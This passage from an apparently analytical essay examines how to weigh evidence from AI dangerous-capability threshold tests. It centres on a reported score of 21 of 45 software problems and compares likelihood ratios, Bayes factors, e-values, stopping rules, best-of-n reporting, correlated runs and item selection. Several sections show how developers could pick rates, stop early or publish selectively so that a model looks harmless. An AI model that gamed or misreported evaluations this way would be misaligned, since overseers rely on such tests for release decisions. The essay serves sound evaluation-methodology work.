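Bartroff and colleagues propose calculating the lower edge instead. The examiner sets the upper edge, the maximum length of the test and the acceptable error rates, which together determine the lower edge that the test can reliably distinguish from the upper one. With an upper edge of 60%, 45 problems and both error rates at 5%, the lower edge is about 36%. The score of 21 is low enough for the test to clear the model, but it favours 36% over 60% by only 1.7 to 1. With 450 problems, the lower edge would be about 52%. This is a sensible way to plan a test, but it doesn't help a developer decide which models are harmless, because the lower edge depends on how many problems the developer happens to have.

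The choice of rates can change the ratio for the same 21 problems enormously.

| Lower and upper rate | Rate favoured | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 35% and 55% | 55% | 1.9 |
| 45% and 55% | 45% | 1.8 |
| 40% and 60% | 40% | 3.4 |
| 30% and 70% | 30% | 13 |
| 20% and 80% | 20% | 64 |
| 40% and 80% | 40% | 135,000 |

Neither 20% nor 80% is a plausible success rate after this score. A model with a success rate of 20% would solve 21 or more of the problems only about once in 20,000 tests, and 80% fits the score even less well. The ratio of 64 looks like strong evidence of low ability, but it shows only that 20% fits better than 80%.

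Mayo would want developers to name the two rates in advance, but they also need to give a reason for choosing the higher one. Otherwise, a developer that wanted a reassuring result could announce beforehand that it will compare 40% with 80%. If a model then solved 27 of the 45 problems, it would be four problems over Anthropic's threshold, but the result would still favour the harmless rate of 40% by 2.9 to 1.

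The best reason for choosing particular rates would be a measurement. If the developer tests a model known to have the capability, as Kaur recommends, that model's success rate can serve as the upper rate. The success rate of a model known to lack the capability can serve as the lower one. Kaur stresses that these rates depend on how the testers prompt the model and score its answers, as well as on the model itself. The developer therefore has to test the reference models in the same way as the new one.

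Reference models make the choice of success rate harder to manipulate, but they still leave a range. If a capable model solves 27 of 45 problems, the rates within Royall's benchmark of 8 run from 45% to 74%, so the developer would have to test it much more thoroughly than the new model to narrow that range. Capable models may also differ from one another, with one solving 55% of the problems and another 80%. The cautious choice is the lowest rate that a capable model has shown, since a higher one would make a weaker but still dangerous model look harmless.

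### Averaging over each side

Bayesian statisticians average the likelihood over each side of the threshold, using a prior distribution as the weights. The ratio of the two averages is a Bayes factor. Royall's followers reject the use of these weights.

The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. The probability of solving exactly 21 problems is 2.9% when averaged over all rates below 50%, and 1.4% when averaged over all rates above 50%. The Bayes factor is therefore about 2 to 1 in favour of a rate below 50%. If both sides of the threshold were equally probable beforehand, the model now has a 67% chance of being below it.

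Harold Jeffreys, who introduced Bayes factors in 1935, described any value under about 3.2 as barely worth mentioning. Royall's benchmarks lead to the same conclusion in this case.

Other priors give different Bayes factors. This table shows the Bayes factor for 21 of 45 when a reader thinks that only some of the rates on each side of the threshold are possible, and that those rates are equally plausible.

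| Possible rates below 50% | Possible rates above 50% | Side favoured | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50% | 50–100% | below | 2.0 |
| 40–50% | 50–60% | below | 1.7 |
| 40–50% | 50–100% | below | 7.5 |
| 0–50% | 50–60% | above | 2.2 |

In the last row, the below-threshold score correctly counts as evidence that the model is above the threshold. If weak models could solve anywhere from 0% to 50% of such problems but capable ones always solved between 50% and 60%, a score close to 50% would be more typical of a capable model. Someone who knows that the last few models all scored just over 50% might reasonably have such a prior.

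Bickel objects that a Bayes factor can favour a hypothesis over another that it implies. The score of 21 favours a rate of exactly 46.7% over "below 50%" by about 4 to 1, although any model with that rate is below 50%. A Bayesian can reply that the narrower hypothesis never becomes more probable than the wider one. The average likelihood for "below 50%" is lower because it includes many rates that make a score of 21 unlikely, and a hypothesis that makes a riskier, more precise prediction should gain more support when that prediction comes true.

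The Bayesian approach can also average over unknown quantities, such as the difficulty of each problem, which is difficult in Royall's approach. It combines tests consistently, because the beliefs after one test become the prior for the next. Evans answers the complaint that priors are arbitrary by pointing out that researchers can use established methods to obtain them from experts and can check whether the data contradict them.

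He also proposes calculating, before the test, how often the chosen prior would produce evidence for a hypothesis that is false by a margin that matters. With a uniform prior, any score of 22 or lower favours "below 50%", so the error rates are the same as for Anthropic's threshold, such as 9% for a model with a true rate of 60%. A developer could therefore use Bayes factors and still report the error rates that Neyman's followers want.

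### From a ratio to a release decision

The strongest reason to use a prior is that the developer has to act after the test, and it can't work out what to believe or do from a ratio alone. Evans gives the example of someone who draws a number between one and a million and reveals only that it belongs to a certain set of 1,000 numbers. For any particular number in the set, the Bayes factor is about 1,000, which is decisive on Jeffreys's scale, but the chance that it is the number drawn is only one in 1,000.

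Kaur shows how to get from a ratio to a decision. Releasing a model is worthwhile if the expected cost of releasing it is no higher than the expected cost of holding it back:

P(unsafe) × cost of an unsafe release ≤ P(acceptable) × cost of an unnecessary delay

Both probabilities take the test result into account. Let *L* be the cost of an unsafe release divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay, and let *O* be the odds, before the test, that the model is unsafe. Rearranging the inequality shows that the developer should release the model only if

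P(result if unsafe) / P(result if acceptable) ≤ 1 / (*L* × *O*)

The left-hand side is a likelihood ratio with the unsafe hypothesis on top, so smaller values are more reassuring. The right-hand side is the cut-off, which gets stricter if an unsafe release would be worse or if the model seemed more dangerous before the test.

Suppose an unsafe model has a 60% chance of solving each software problem and an acceptable model has a 40% chance. The score of 21 then gives a likelihood ratio of 0.30 for unsafe over acceptable. If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and the odds beforehand are even, the ratio must be below about 0.01 to justify release, so 0.30 is about 30 times too high. On these assumptions, the model has a 23% chance of being unsafe. Measured in unnecessary delays, the expected loss is 23 from releasing it and 0.77 from holding it back. The developer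 should release the model only if it solves 16 problems or fewer.

The prior odds matter as much as the costs. If the developer had good reason beforehand to put the odds of danger at only 1 to 20, the cut-off would be 0.2 and a score of 20 would be low enough. At odds of 1 to 50, the cut-off would be 0.5 and a score of 21 would be low enough too.

We can also work backwards from a threshold to the prior odds it requires. If a score of 22 were enough to release a model, and an unsafe release were 100 times as bad as a delay, the rule would make sense only if the odds of danger before the test were at most about 1 to 67. A developer that uses such a threshold is relying on prior odds and on a judgment of how bad each error would be, even if it never mentions them. The best argument for stating them is that critics can then challenge the numbers. In the actual case, the two errors were closer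 in severity because Opus 4.5 was already under the stronger security.

Strict cut-offs can require very large tests. Kaur calculates how many harmless answers in a row a model must give to a list of harmful prompts to meet the cut-off of 0.01, again with an acceptable rate half the unsafe one. The model needs 915 if the unsafe rate is one in 100, about 9,200 if it is one in 1,000, and about 92,000 if it is one in 10,000.

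The formula simplifies the decision by treating all unsafe models as equally bad, but a model that solves 95% of hard software problems is probably a bigger concern than one that solves 60%. A full Bayesian analysis would assign a loss to every success rate and average over all of them. It would also remove the need for a sharp threshold, because the loss for a model at 51% would be only slightly larger than for one at 49%.

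### Whose prior?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Royall's followers think scientific reports should contain only objective likelihoods, which readers can combine with their own priors.

This division of labour suits AI evaluations in one respect, because the developer bears most of the losses from a delay but little of the harm from a disaster. If it published only its final probability, regulators and critics could not separate the test result from the company's optimism. If it publishes the likelihood ratio, they can combine it with their own prior odds, as long as they accept the two rates. The whole likelihood curve would let them choose the rates or the prior themselves.

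Lew makes a similar case in his exchange with Mayo. He complains that discussions of Royall's law dwell on pairs of hypotheses, although the books by Royall and other leading supporters of likelihood are full of graphs of whole likelihood functions. He also thinks scientists should consider error rates, possible gains and losses, and prior information, but separately from the likelihood. He compares these to a car's colour, style and fuel economy, which a sensible buyer would not combine into a single score. Mayo replies that anyone who adds these considerations has left Royall's account of evidence, and that postponing them makes little sense when the inference has to be made now.

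Her point about timing holds for release decisions. A scientific question can stay open while readers disagree, but a company has to release a model or hold it back, and the public then lives with that choice. Outsiders should get the likelihood curve, and the people who make the decision should also tell them what prior odds they used and how bad they judged each kind of error to be.

### When the choice of method matters

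The developer's choice of method hardly matters far from the threshold. The following table gives the ratio in favour of the lower hypothesis for three scores.

| Score | Best fit on each side of 50% | 40% against 60% | Uniform prior on each side of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 45 | 1,600 | 25,000 | 13,000 |
| 21 of 45 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 210 of 450 | 2.7 | 190,000 | 12 |

Every method gives overwhelming evidence of low ability when the model solves 10 of 45 problems, and weak evidence when it solves 21 of 45. The methods disagree widely only in the last row, where the model solves the same share of problems as Opus 4.5 but on a test ten times as long. That result nearly rules out a true solve rate of 60% but leaves some doubt about whether the rate is below 50%.

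More data would therefore not settle which method is right, because that depends on whether a success rate of 50% is dangerous in itself. If models only become dangerous at around 60%, comparing 40% with 60% is useful, and the huge ratio in the last row is reassuring. If a model at 50% is already dangerous, that ratio is irrelevant, and the developer should compare 50% with something lower or average over the rates on each side of the threshold. The developer could find this out by testing reference models, but not by arguing about the foundations of statistics.

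A shared default would help until then. Robinson (2019), in *What Properties Might Statistical Inferences Reasonably be Expected to Have?*, expects statisticians to eventually treat personal priors as the ideal in principle, but often use standard procedures in well-defined standard situations. Threshold tests are similar enough for a standard procedure to work. For example, developers could agree on a uniform prior and explain any departure from it. They could also record how often models with a given score later turned out to have the capability, so that evidence could gradually replace guesses about the prior odds.

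## Whether one reported result came from one run

The likelihood ratio of 3.4 for 21 of 45 assumes that Claude Opus 4.5 attempted each problem once and that Anthropic reported whatever score came out. But Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4.5 (copies saved at different points in training), including some without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. It ran the best-performing snapshots with and without extended thinking, and on agentic tasks it sampled each snapshot several times. Staff also studied the model's failures and rewrote the prompts to prevent them. For the 45 software problems, Anthropic defined its threshold as an average over ten trials but reported a whole number of solved problems, without explaining how it got 21 from ten trials.

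How much this matters depends on what the developer repeated, and on how it chose the result it published.

### When the tester decides to stop

Suppose two statisticians watch a coin land tails five times and then heads. In this example, which Lew uses, one of them had planned six tosses and the other had planned to keep tossing until the first head. Both want to know whether the coin is fair. For the first, the results at least as extreme are zero heads or one head in six tosses, and a fair coin gives one of these 7 times in 64, so the p-value is 0.109. For the second, they are all the sequences that start with five tails, so the p-value is 1/32, or 0.031. Only the second statistician has a significant result. (Lew's paper prints the two p-values the wrong way round.)

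As in Neath's example with 12 trials, the likelihood functions under the two plans differ only by a constant factor. If the coin lands heads with probability θ, the result has probability 6θ(1 − θ)⁵ under the first plan and θ(1 − θ)⁵ under the second. The factor of 6 appears because the single head could have come on any of the six tosses, and it cancels in every likelihood ratio. Under the likelihood principle, proportional likelihood functions carry the same evidence.

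In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum derived the likelihood principle from two milder principles that most statisticians accept. Lew recounts in *The likelihood principle does not entail a 'sure thing'* (2015) that Mayo has disputed the proof, Gandenberger has offered a new one, and Birnbaum had turned against the principle by 1969.

The two plans differ less for the software problems. If the tester had planned to stop at the 21st success, and it had come on the 45th problem, the p-value against a 50% success rate would be 0.33 instead of 0.38. Checking the p-value repeatedly during testing can distort the result much more. A tester who applies a two-tailed test at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of data will reject a true hypothesis about 14% of the time. With ten batches the rate is about 19%, and it approaches 100% as more are added. In *Who is allowed to cheat?* (2013),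 Mayo quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who had been telling colleagues since 1950 that a tester willing to go on sampling can be sure of rejecting a true hypothesis at any significance level. A developer that kept adding problems until the score was significantly below 50% would eventually clear a model whose success rate was exactly 50%.

Lew thinks the p-value still points to the right likelihood function in such cases, provided that nobody adjusts it. He simulated experiments that began with five measurements in each group. He ended an experiment if the p-value was below 0.05 or above 0.15. Otherwise, he added five measurements to each group and calculated a new p-value. When there was no true difference, the p-values no longer had the distribution that error control requires. But among the experiments that continued and ended with a p-value of 0.005, the true differences had the same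 distribution as in ordinary experiments with ten measurements per group that gave the same p-value.

In *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)*, Mayo objects that Royall gives a difference of two standard deviations the same weight whether it came from a fixed sample or from "trying and trying again". When she raised this with him at an ecology conference, he replied, "But it's a law!" She returned to the dispute in *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (2025), where she argues that likelihood ratios don't account for how reliable a comparison is.

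Lew and Mayo can both be right about the arithmetic. Lew simulated experiments across a wide range of true differences, so the results show that the stopping rule does not mislead a reader who considered all those differences equally plausible beforehand. Mayo asks what happens when the hypothesis is true and the tester is determined to find evidence against it. Mayo's question is more pressing when a company wants to release its model.

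A stopping rule can also matter when planning a test, even to someone who ignores it when interpreting the results. Backe, a philosopher of science, argues that the rule affects how well an experiment can be expected to distinguish between hypotheses, so Bayesians and frequentists should both reject some plans with optional stopping. A regulator could therefore reject a testing plan because of its stopping rule and still agree with Royall about how to interpret its results.

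### Likelihood ratios under repeated looking

If the two hypotheses are single success rates named in advance, Royall's limit on misleading evidence holds however often the tester looks. A betting game explains why. Start with $1, multiply it by 1.5 whenever the model fails a problem, and cut it to two-thirds whenever the model succeeds. The amount in hand is always the likelihood ratio for a 40% success rate over a 60% one. If the true rate is 60%, the average multiplier is

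0.6 × ⅔ + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1

so the game is fair. No rule for when to quit can make a fair game profitable on average, and the player can never hold less than nothing. In 1939 the mathematician Jean Ville proved that the chance of *ever* reaching $8 in such a game is therefore at most 1/8.

Looking after every problem can't raise the chance of misleading evidence above 12.5%, and the actual chance here is a little lower. A ratio of at least 8 requires six more failures than successes. A model with a 60% success rate will reach that point within 45 problems about 7% of the time, and within an unlimited number of problems 8.8% of the time. A tester who looked only once, after 45 problems, would get such misleading evidence 1.2% of the time, so looking after every problem makes it about six times as common.

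This protection disappears if the tester compares a fixed rate with whichever rate fits best. A model with a true success rate of 50% fails its first three problems one time in eight. The best-fitting rate is then zero, which gives three failures a probability of 1, against 1/8 for a rate of 50%. The ratio is 8 to 1, so if the tester checks after every problem, the chance of having seen a ratio of at least 8 in favour of a lower rate reaches the 12.5% limit by the third problem. By the eighth it is 13.7%, and it continues to rise towards certainty. For a single check after 45 problems, it was 1.8%.

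The best-fitting rate causes trouble because the tester chooses it after seeing the results. One remedy is to predict each result using a rate estimated only from the earlier problems. The tester could start by predicting a success rate of 50%, then lower it to 33% after one failure and 25% after two. Three failures would then have a probability of 0.50 × 0.67 × 0.75, or 0.25. Compared with 1/8, that gives a ratio of 2 instead of 8, and the limit on misleading evidence holds again.

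### E-values and e-processes

Statisticians have built a general measure of evidence on this idea. An e-value is a non-negative number that a tester calculates from the data by a rule whose average result is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. The tester can read it as the payout on a $1 bet against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the chance of an e-value of 20 or more is at most 5%, so a tester using the usual 5% significance level can reject the hypothesis at 20. An e-process is a running version that the tester updates as data arrive, and if the hypothesis is true, its chance of ever reaching 20 is also at most 5%. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of ten years of statistical reform, calls this theory the period's "most technically novel development".

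*E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) presents e-values as a way to combine the advantages of likelihood ratios and p-values. The likelihood ratio between two fixed success rates is an e-process, but e-values also work for ranges. A bet against "60% or more" has to be fair or unfavourable at every rate in that range. A bet on 40% against 60% meets this condition, because the bettor loses faster at rates above 60%. The score of 21 therefore gives an e-value of 3.4 against the whole range, and the error guarantee still holds.

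E-values are also better suited to tests that grow in stages. Chugg and colleagues describe a clinical trial of 50 patients that ends with a promising p-value of 0.1, after which the boss pays for another 30. The usual methods of combining p-values no longer work, because they assume that the second batch would have followed whatever the first one showed. Even if the boss decides against adding patients, the original p-value is invalid if a different result would have led to more. AI developers will often be in this position, since an ambiguous score is a natural reason to run another test. With e-values, researchers can multiply the results of the two batches.

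The guarantee makes it harder to reach the threshold for significance. The score of 21 is significant against "60% or more" at the 5% level (p = 0.048), but its e-value of 3.4 is far below the threshold of 20. Even choosing the best-fitting rate with hindsight would raise it only to 5.1. Being free to stop early partly makes up for this. If the true success rate is 40%, the bet takes 40 problems on average to reach 20, fewer than the 45 that Anthropic used, although an unlucky test could take many more.

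E-values also depend on the choice of bet. A tester could stake everything on a score of 21 or lower. A model with a 60% success rate scores that low 4.8% of the time, so a fair payout is 20.7, and the result that gave 3.4 would now count as significant. A score of 22 would pay nothing. Chugg and colleagues acknowledge that e-values are not unique, and reply that users of p-values and Bayes factors face choices too. That is fair, but developers would then have to register the bet before the test, as they would the two success rates for a likelihood ratio.

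E-values generally measure only evidence against a hypothesis. A bet that always returns its $1 stake meets the definition of an e-value, but it returns the same $1 whether the model is dangerous or harmless. A low e-value against "60% or more" is therefore not necessarily evidence that the model is dangerous, unless the bet is a likelihood ratio between two hypotheses that both describe plausible models.

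Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) apply these methods to AI evaluation in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*. They consider audits of perhaps 10 to 50 cases, in which the auditor chooses each case based on earlier results and can stop at any time. Their simplest e-process multiplies likelihood ratios that compare a success rate somewhat below a performance threshold with a rate exactly at it. If the product grows large enough, the auditor can conclude that the system performs too poorly on some type of input. In some of their experiments, 20 observations were enough for a firm conclusion.

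Alongside the first test, they test the hypothesis that the auditor's strategy will eventually find such a weakness. Rejecting this hypothesis shows that the system has survived this particular audit. The rejection shows that the system has no such weakness only if the auditor is good enough to find any that exists, and they warn against drawing sweeping conclusions from audits by weak auditors.

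*CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes to reduce the amount of marking. It selects the most informative test items, has them marked one at a time and stops once the confidence interval for the model's performance is narrow enough. For a threshold test, it might be more useful to stop once the interval no longer includes the threshold.

### Best scores

Royall's view that stopping rules don't affect the evidence does not cover unreported scores. If a developer runs a test five times and publishes only the highest score, the observation is "the best of five scores was 21", and applying the law of likelihood means comparing the probability of that observation under each hypothesis.

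Anthropic reports maximum scores for some tests. It ran its automated biology tests on multiple snapshots of Opus 4.5 and published the highest score from any of them to estimate the upper limit of the model's ability. The 84.5% on the first long virology task was a "max of 5" score. On a reinforcement-learning task, the best score of 0.975 was above the threshold of 0.9, but the average was below it. The calculation is easiest to follow with the score of 21 of 45, though Anthropic does not describe that score as a maximum.

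Let *F*(*k*) be the probability that one run produces a score of *k* or lower. The best of *m* independent runs is *k* or lower only if every run is, which has a probability of *F*(*k*)^*m*. Subtracting the cases in which every run scores below *k* leaves

P(best score = *k*) = *F*(*k*)^*m* − *F*(*k* − 1)^*m*

With a 40% success rate, *F*(21) is 0.856 and *F*(20) is 0.778, so the probability that the better of two runs scores 21 is 0.856² − 0.778², or 0.129. With a 60% success rate, *F*(21) is 0.048 and *F*(20) is 0.025, so the probability is 0.0017. The likelihood ratio is therefore 75 in favour of 40%, compared with 3.4 for a single run.

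| Independent runs | Best score of 21 | Best score of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 to 1 for 40% | 38 to 1 for 60% |
| 2 | 75 to 1 for 40% | 19 to 1 for 60% |
| 3 | 1,600 to 1 for 40% | 9.6 to 1 for 60% |
| 5 | 690,000 to 1 for 40% | 2.4 to 1 for 60% |

A reader who mistakes the best of five scores for the result of a single run will underestimate how strongly a low score indicates low ability. A model with a 60% success rate scores 21 or lower in about one run in 20, so it is very unlikely to score that low in all five. The same reader will overestimate how strongly a high score indicates high ability, because even a model with a 40% success rate has five chances at a lucky score. Both mistakes make the model look more capable than it is, so publishing the maximum errs on the side of caution in dangerous-capability tests.

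Publishing only the lowest score would have the opposite effect. If 21 were the lowest of five independent scores, it would favour 60% over 40% by about 200 to 1, but a reader who thought it came from a single run would treat it as mild evidence for 40%. Few developers would do this openly, but a company that kept adjusting its setup and published the first score below the threshold would be doing something similar.

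The formula requires *m*, which is hard to count when staff refine prompts as they go. It also assumes that every run has the same success rate. But a better prompt may raise the rate, and snapshots from different stages of training may differ in ability. If the snapshots differ, the maximum is mainly evidence about the strongest one, whose ability may well be what the developer wants to know.

A related score, pass@5, counts a task as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds. Opus 4.5's result of 0.912 on the second virology task was a pass@5 score. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a pass@5 of 91.2% would correspond to a success rate of 38% per attempt, and a pass@5 of 21 out of 45 to 12%. Pass@5 is a sensible measure of danger if a malicious user can keep trying, but a threshold for single attempts means something quite different when a developer applies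 it to pass@5.

The very large ratios in the table also depend on the runs being independent. If the model solved the same 21 problems every time, five runs would contain no more information than one, and the ratio would stay at 3.4.

### Ten attempts at each problem

How to count an average over ten trials depends on the same question. If Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 210 of 450 attempts, ten at each of 45 problems, the likelihood ratio for a 40% success rate over a 60% one would be about 190,000 if the attempts were independent, but 3.4 if all ten attempts at each problem had the same outcome.

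The intraclass correlation, usually written ρ, measures where a test lies between these extremes. It is 0 if attempts at the same problem resemble each other no more than attempts at different problems do, and 1 if they always agree. With *R* attempts at each problem, the variance of the average score is larger than it would be for independent attempts by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (*R* − 1) × ρ

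Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the number of independent attempts that would be equally informative. Raising the likelihood ratio to the power of one over the design effect shrinks it to match. Baskurt and Strug used this kind of adjustment for data from relatives.

| Correlation (ρ) | Equivalent independent attempts | Ratio for 40% over 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 450 | 190,000 |
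| 0.2 | 161 | 77 |
| 0.59 | 71 | 6.9 |
| 0.74 | 58 | 4.9 |
| 0.95 | 47 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 45 | 3.4 |

The values 0.59, 0.74 and 0.95 are the lowest, median and highest correlations from *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which gave 16 models 99 recent coding problems from LeetCode, with two prompts and five runs for each. On average, a model either solved a problem in all five runs or failed it in all five about 80% of the time. If results on Anthropic's problems were similarly correlated, ten attempts at each would raise the ratio from 3.4 to between 3.6 and 6.9, still below Royall's benchmark of 8.

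In the same experiment, even an unlimited number of runs would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by at most 14%. Most of the uncertainty came from which problems happened to be in the test, and only new problems can reduce that. Two or three runs per problem are still worth having, because a tester cannot estimate the correlation from a single run per problem.

The right interval also depends on what the developer wants to know. Treating all the runs as independent gave an interval about half as wide as it should have been for predicting performance on new problems. That interval was about twice as wide as necessary for performance on the same 99 problems, where the only remaining uncertainty was how consistently the model solved each one. A developer that wants to rule out a dangerous capability needs the interval for new problems, because a malicious user will be working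 on different problems from those in the test.

These correlations come from one set of short problems run at a low temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. At a higher temperature, or on tasks with many steps, chance may affect the outcome of each attempt more, and the correlation may be lower. Developers would have to measure the correlation on their own tests.

### The beta-binomial model

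The design effect is a correction to the binomial model. The beta-binomial model instead starts from the assumption that problems differ in difficulty. Each problem has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *a* and *b*. The average success rate is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and the correlation is

ρ = 1/(*a* + *b* + 1)

The probability of *y* successes in *R* attempts at one problem is

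C(*R*, *y*) × B(*a* + *y*, *b* + *R* − *y*) / B(*a*, *b*)

where B is the beta function, which makes the beta distribution's total probability equal 1. Multiplying these probabilities over all 45 problems gives the likelihood function for *a* and *b*, from which a tester can compare average success rates of 40% and 60%.

A large *a* + *b* means the problems are about equally hard, and the model becomes the ordinary binomial. A small *a* + *b* means the AI nearly always solves some problems and nearly always fails the others. With an average success rate of 50% and a correlation of 0.74, *a* and *b* are both about 0.17, and the model predicts that all ten attempts will have the same outcome on 65% of problems. The binomial model predicts this for only 0.2% of problems, so a quick look at the results for individual problems is often enough to reject the binomial.

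This approach addresses part of Evans's complaint about unknown difficulties. The tester needs only two numbers instead of 45 separate difficulties, but still needs a value for the second number, the correlation. A follower of Royall could use the best-fitting value, but would then lose the guarantee against misleading evidence when the data are checked repeatedly. A Bayesian would average over a prior. The estimate can also be unstable when nearly all the problems are either always solved or never solved, as Zhou, Wen and colleagues found with their data.

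*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) uses a Bayesian model for tests whose questions come in groups, such as several questions about the same passage of text. The model gives each group its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution around the overall rate, and averages over both the overall rate and the amount of variation between groups. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the usual intervals for large samples, but the paper advises against relying on it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, which includes most dangerous-capability tests.

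### Problems from the same source

Even one attempt at each problem may not give 45 independent trials. The software problems come from projects on GitHub, and a model that has learned one project's code well may do better on all its bugs. If the 45 problems came from nine projects, with five from each, and the correlation within a project were 0.2, the design effect would be 1.8. The test would be as informative as 25 independent problems, and the ratio of 3.4 would fall to 2.0.

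This correlation is harder to measure than the one between repeated attempts. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) explains that some benchmarks draw on only two to ten sources, and that the standard corrections then tend to understate the uncertainty. If each category of problem comes from a single source, no analysis of the results can show how much the sources differ. Small pilot studies don't help much, because designers of medical trials have found that pilots are usually too small to estimate such correlations precisely. To improve the estimate, the developer has to find problems from more projects, because running the model again on the same problems adds nothing to it.

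## How the choice of test items breaks the comparison

A developer that looks for problems from more projects also has to decide which ones to keep. It may prefer problems that earlier models failed, because easy ones reveal little, or discard problems whose solutions the model seems to have memorised. Both are reasonable ways to improve a test, but they change the score to expect from a capable model, and a likelihood ratio that ignores this change can favour the wrong hypothesis. The ratio of 3.4 for a score of 21 out of 45 assumes that a model with a 60% success rate would solve about 60% of whichever problems were scored.

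### The likelihood of a selected score

Suppose a developer gives a model many problems but reports only 24 that it failed. The usual calculation treats zero successes in 24 as evidence of almost 17,000 to 1 for a 40% success rate over a 60% one. In fact the score is no evidence at all, because a model of either ability would have scored zero. (It would be evidence if the reader knew how many problems the model attempted before it had failed 24.)

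To correct the calculation, the reader needs the probability of each result given that the problem is in the score. If *x* is the result on one problem and *p* is the model's success rate, this is

P(*x* | kept, *p*) = P(*x* | *p*) × P(kept | *x*, *p*) / P(kept | *p*)

The usual calculation uses only P(*x* | *p*), which is correct if the choice of problems has nothing to do with the results, because the rest of the formula then equals 1. In the extreme example, the developer keeps every failure and no successes, so the corrected probability of a failure is (1 − *p*) × 1 / (1 − *p*), which is 1 at every success rate.

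Statisticians call this a selection model. *Bayesian Analysis of Selection Models* (Bayarri and DeGroot, 1987) is an early treatment, and *Robust Bayesian Analysis of Selection Models* (Bayarri and Berger, 1998) describes the case in which the chance of keeping an observation depends only on its value. In that case, the analyst divides the ordinary likelihood by the overall probability of selection, once for each observation. With 45 problems, the divisor is that probability raised to the 45th power, so a small difference in it between two hypotheses can outweigh everything else.

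*Inference and missing data* (Rubin, 1976) works out when an analyst may ignore the process that removed some of the data. For likelihoods, the main condition is that the data are "missing at random", meaning that, given the results that remain, the chance of this particular pattern of gaps does not depend on what the missing results were. The unknown quantities that govern the gaps must also be distinct from the one the analyst wants to estimate. For p-values, the chance of the gaps must not depend on the remaining results either.

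The two conditions explain much of the dispute about stopping rules. If a tester stops because of a poor start, which items go untested depends only on results in the report, so the likelihood ratio is safe but the p-value isn't. A developer that drops solved problems violates both conditions.

### What the tester knows and what the reader knows

The tester and the reader of a report can therefore have different likelihood functions for the same test. *My likelihood depends on your frequency properties* (2014) illustrates this with two scientists. Alice measures many quantities and publishes a likelihood ratio only when she finds evidence worth mentioning. She never uses p-values, and her own conclusions don't depend on what she chooses to publish. But Bob, who only reads her papers, needs her error rates, meaning how often she finds strong evidence when there is an effect and when there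 isn't. If he accepts the published ratios without accounting for these rates, he will end up believing in every effect, real or not.

The same thing could happen with dangerous-capability evaluations. Suppose a developer runs many tests of 45 problems, publishes only those that favour a 40% success rate over 60% by at least 8 to 1, and doesn't disclose how many others it ran. Every published score will be 19 or lower. A score of 19 seems to favour 40% by 17 to 1. A model with a 40% success rate scores 19 or lower 68% of the time, and a model with a 60% rate does so only 1.2% of the time. After dividing each likelihood by that model's chance of a publishable score, 19 favours 60% by 3.3 to 1. This happens because 19 is the highest publishable score, and the stronger model's published scores are more likely to be 19 than the weaker model's.

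Some Bayesians have argued that selection doesn't matter. *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (Senn, 2008) discusses the statistician Philip Dawid's 1994 argument that a Bayesian's conclusions should be the same whether someone chose a quantity in advance or because it looked interesting afterwards, since those conclusions already take account of all the data. When Senn simulated batches of ten drugs, a given measurement predicted the same true activity whether he had picked the drug at random or because it had the best result in its batch.

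This holds only if the drugs are independent draws from a population that the analyst already understands. In another of Senn's examples, one drug scores 3 and the others in its chemical class average 1. The best estimate for the top drug is 2 if the drugs are independent, but close to 1 if the class contains 100 drugs and the analyst assumes they are all equally active. Scores on related tests of one AI model resemble each other in much the same way, so a reader needs the less interesting scores too.

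Dawid's argument also requires the analyst to have all the data, and the reader of a system card doesn't have it. In *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, Yekutieli (2008) treats inference after selection as inference from truncated data, where everything outside a certain range is missing. He shows that a Bayesian must adjust for selection if the unknown quantity is a fixed constant or the prior is uninformative. Royall's followers treat a success rate as a fixed constant, so they have no good reason to skip the adjustment.

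### Problems that an earlier model failed

Developers often make a test harder by removing the problems that current models can solve. Suppose a large pool of problems is half easy and half hard. A strong model solves 90% of the easy problems and 30% of the hard ones, or 60% overall. A weak model solves 70% and 10%, or 40% overall. The developer tries every problem once on last year's model, which has the same solve rates as the weak model, and keeps only the problems it fails. Last year's model fails 30% of the easy problems and 90% of the hard ones, so only a quarter of the problems in the new test are easy.

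On the new test, the strong model should solve 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 30%, or 45%, and the weak one 25%. If a new model solves 21 of 45 items, each success is 1.8 times as probable for a strong model and each failure is 1.36 times as probable for a weak one. Together, the 21 successes favour the strong model by about 229,000 to 1 and the 24 failures favour the weak one by about 1,700 to 1, so the whole score favours the strong model by 134 to 1. A reader who used the rates for the whole pool would conclude that the score favoured the weak model by 3.4 to 1.

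The probability of keeping a problem is 60% whichever model the developer tests next, so the denominator of the formula cancels in this case. The numerator still distorts the comparison, because the filter removes 55% of the problems that the strong model would have solved but fewer than 18% of those it would have failed.

A fair dividing line on the new test would be between 15 and 16 problems solved. If the developer kept its threshold at 50%, a strong model would fall below it 75% of the time, compared with 9% of the time on a random sample from the pool.

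The filter distorts the comparison more when the problems differ more in difficulty. If the strong model solved 70% of the easy problems and 50% of the hard ones, and the weak model 50% and 30%, the score of 21 would still favour the weak model, but by 1.8 to 1 instead of 3.4 to 1. If all the problems were equally hard, which ones last year's model solved would be a matter of luck, and filtering on that wouldn't change the ratio.

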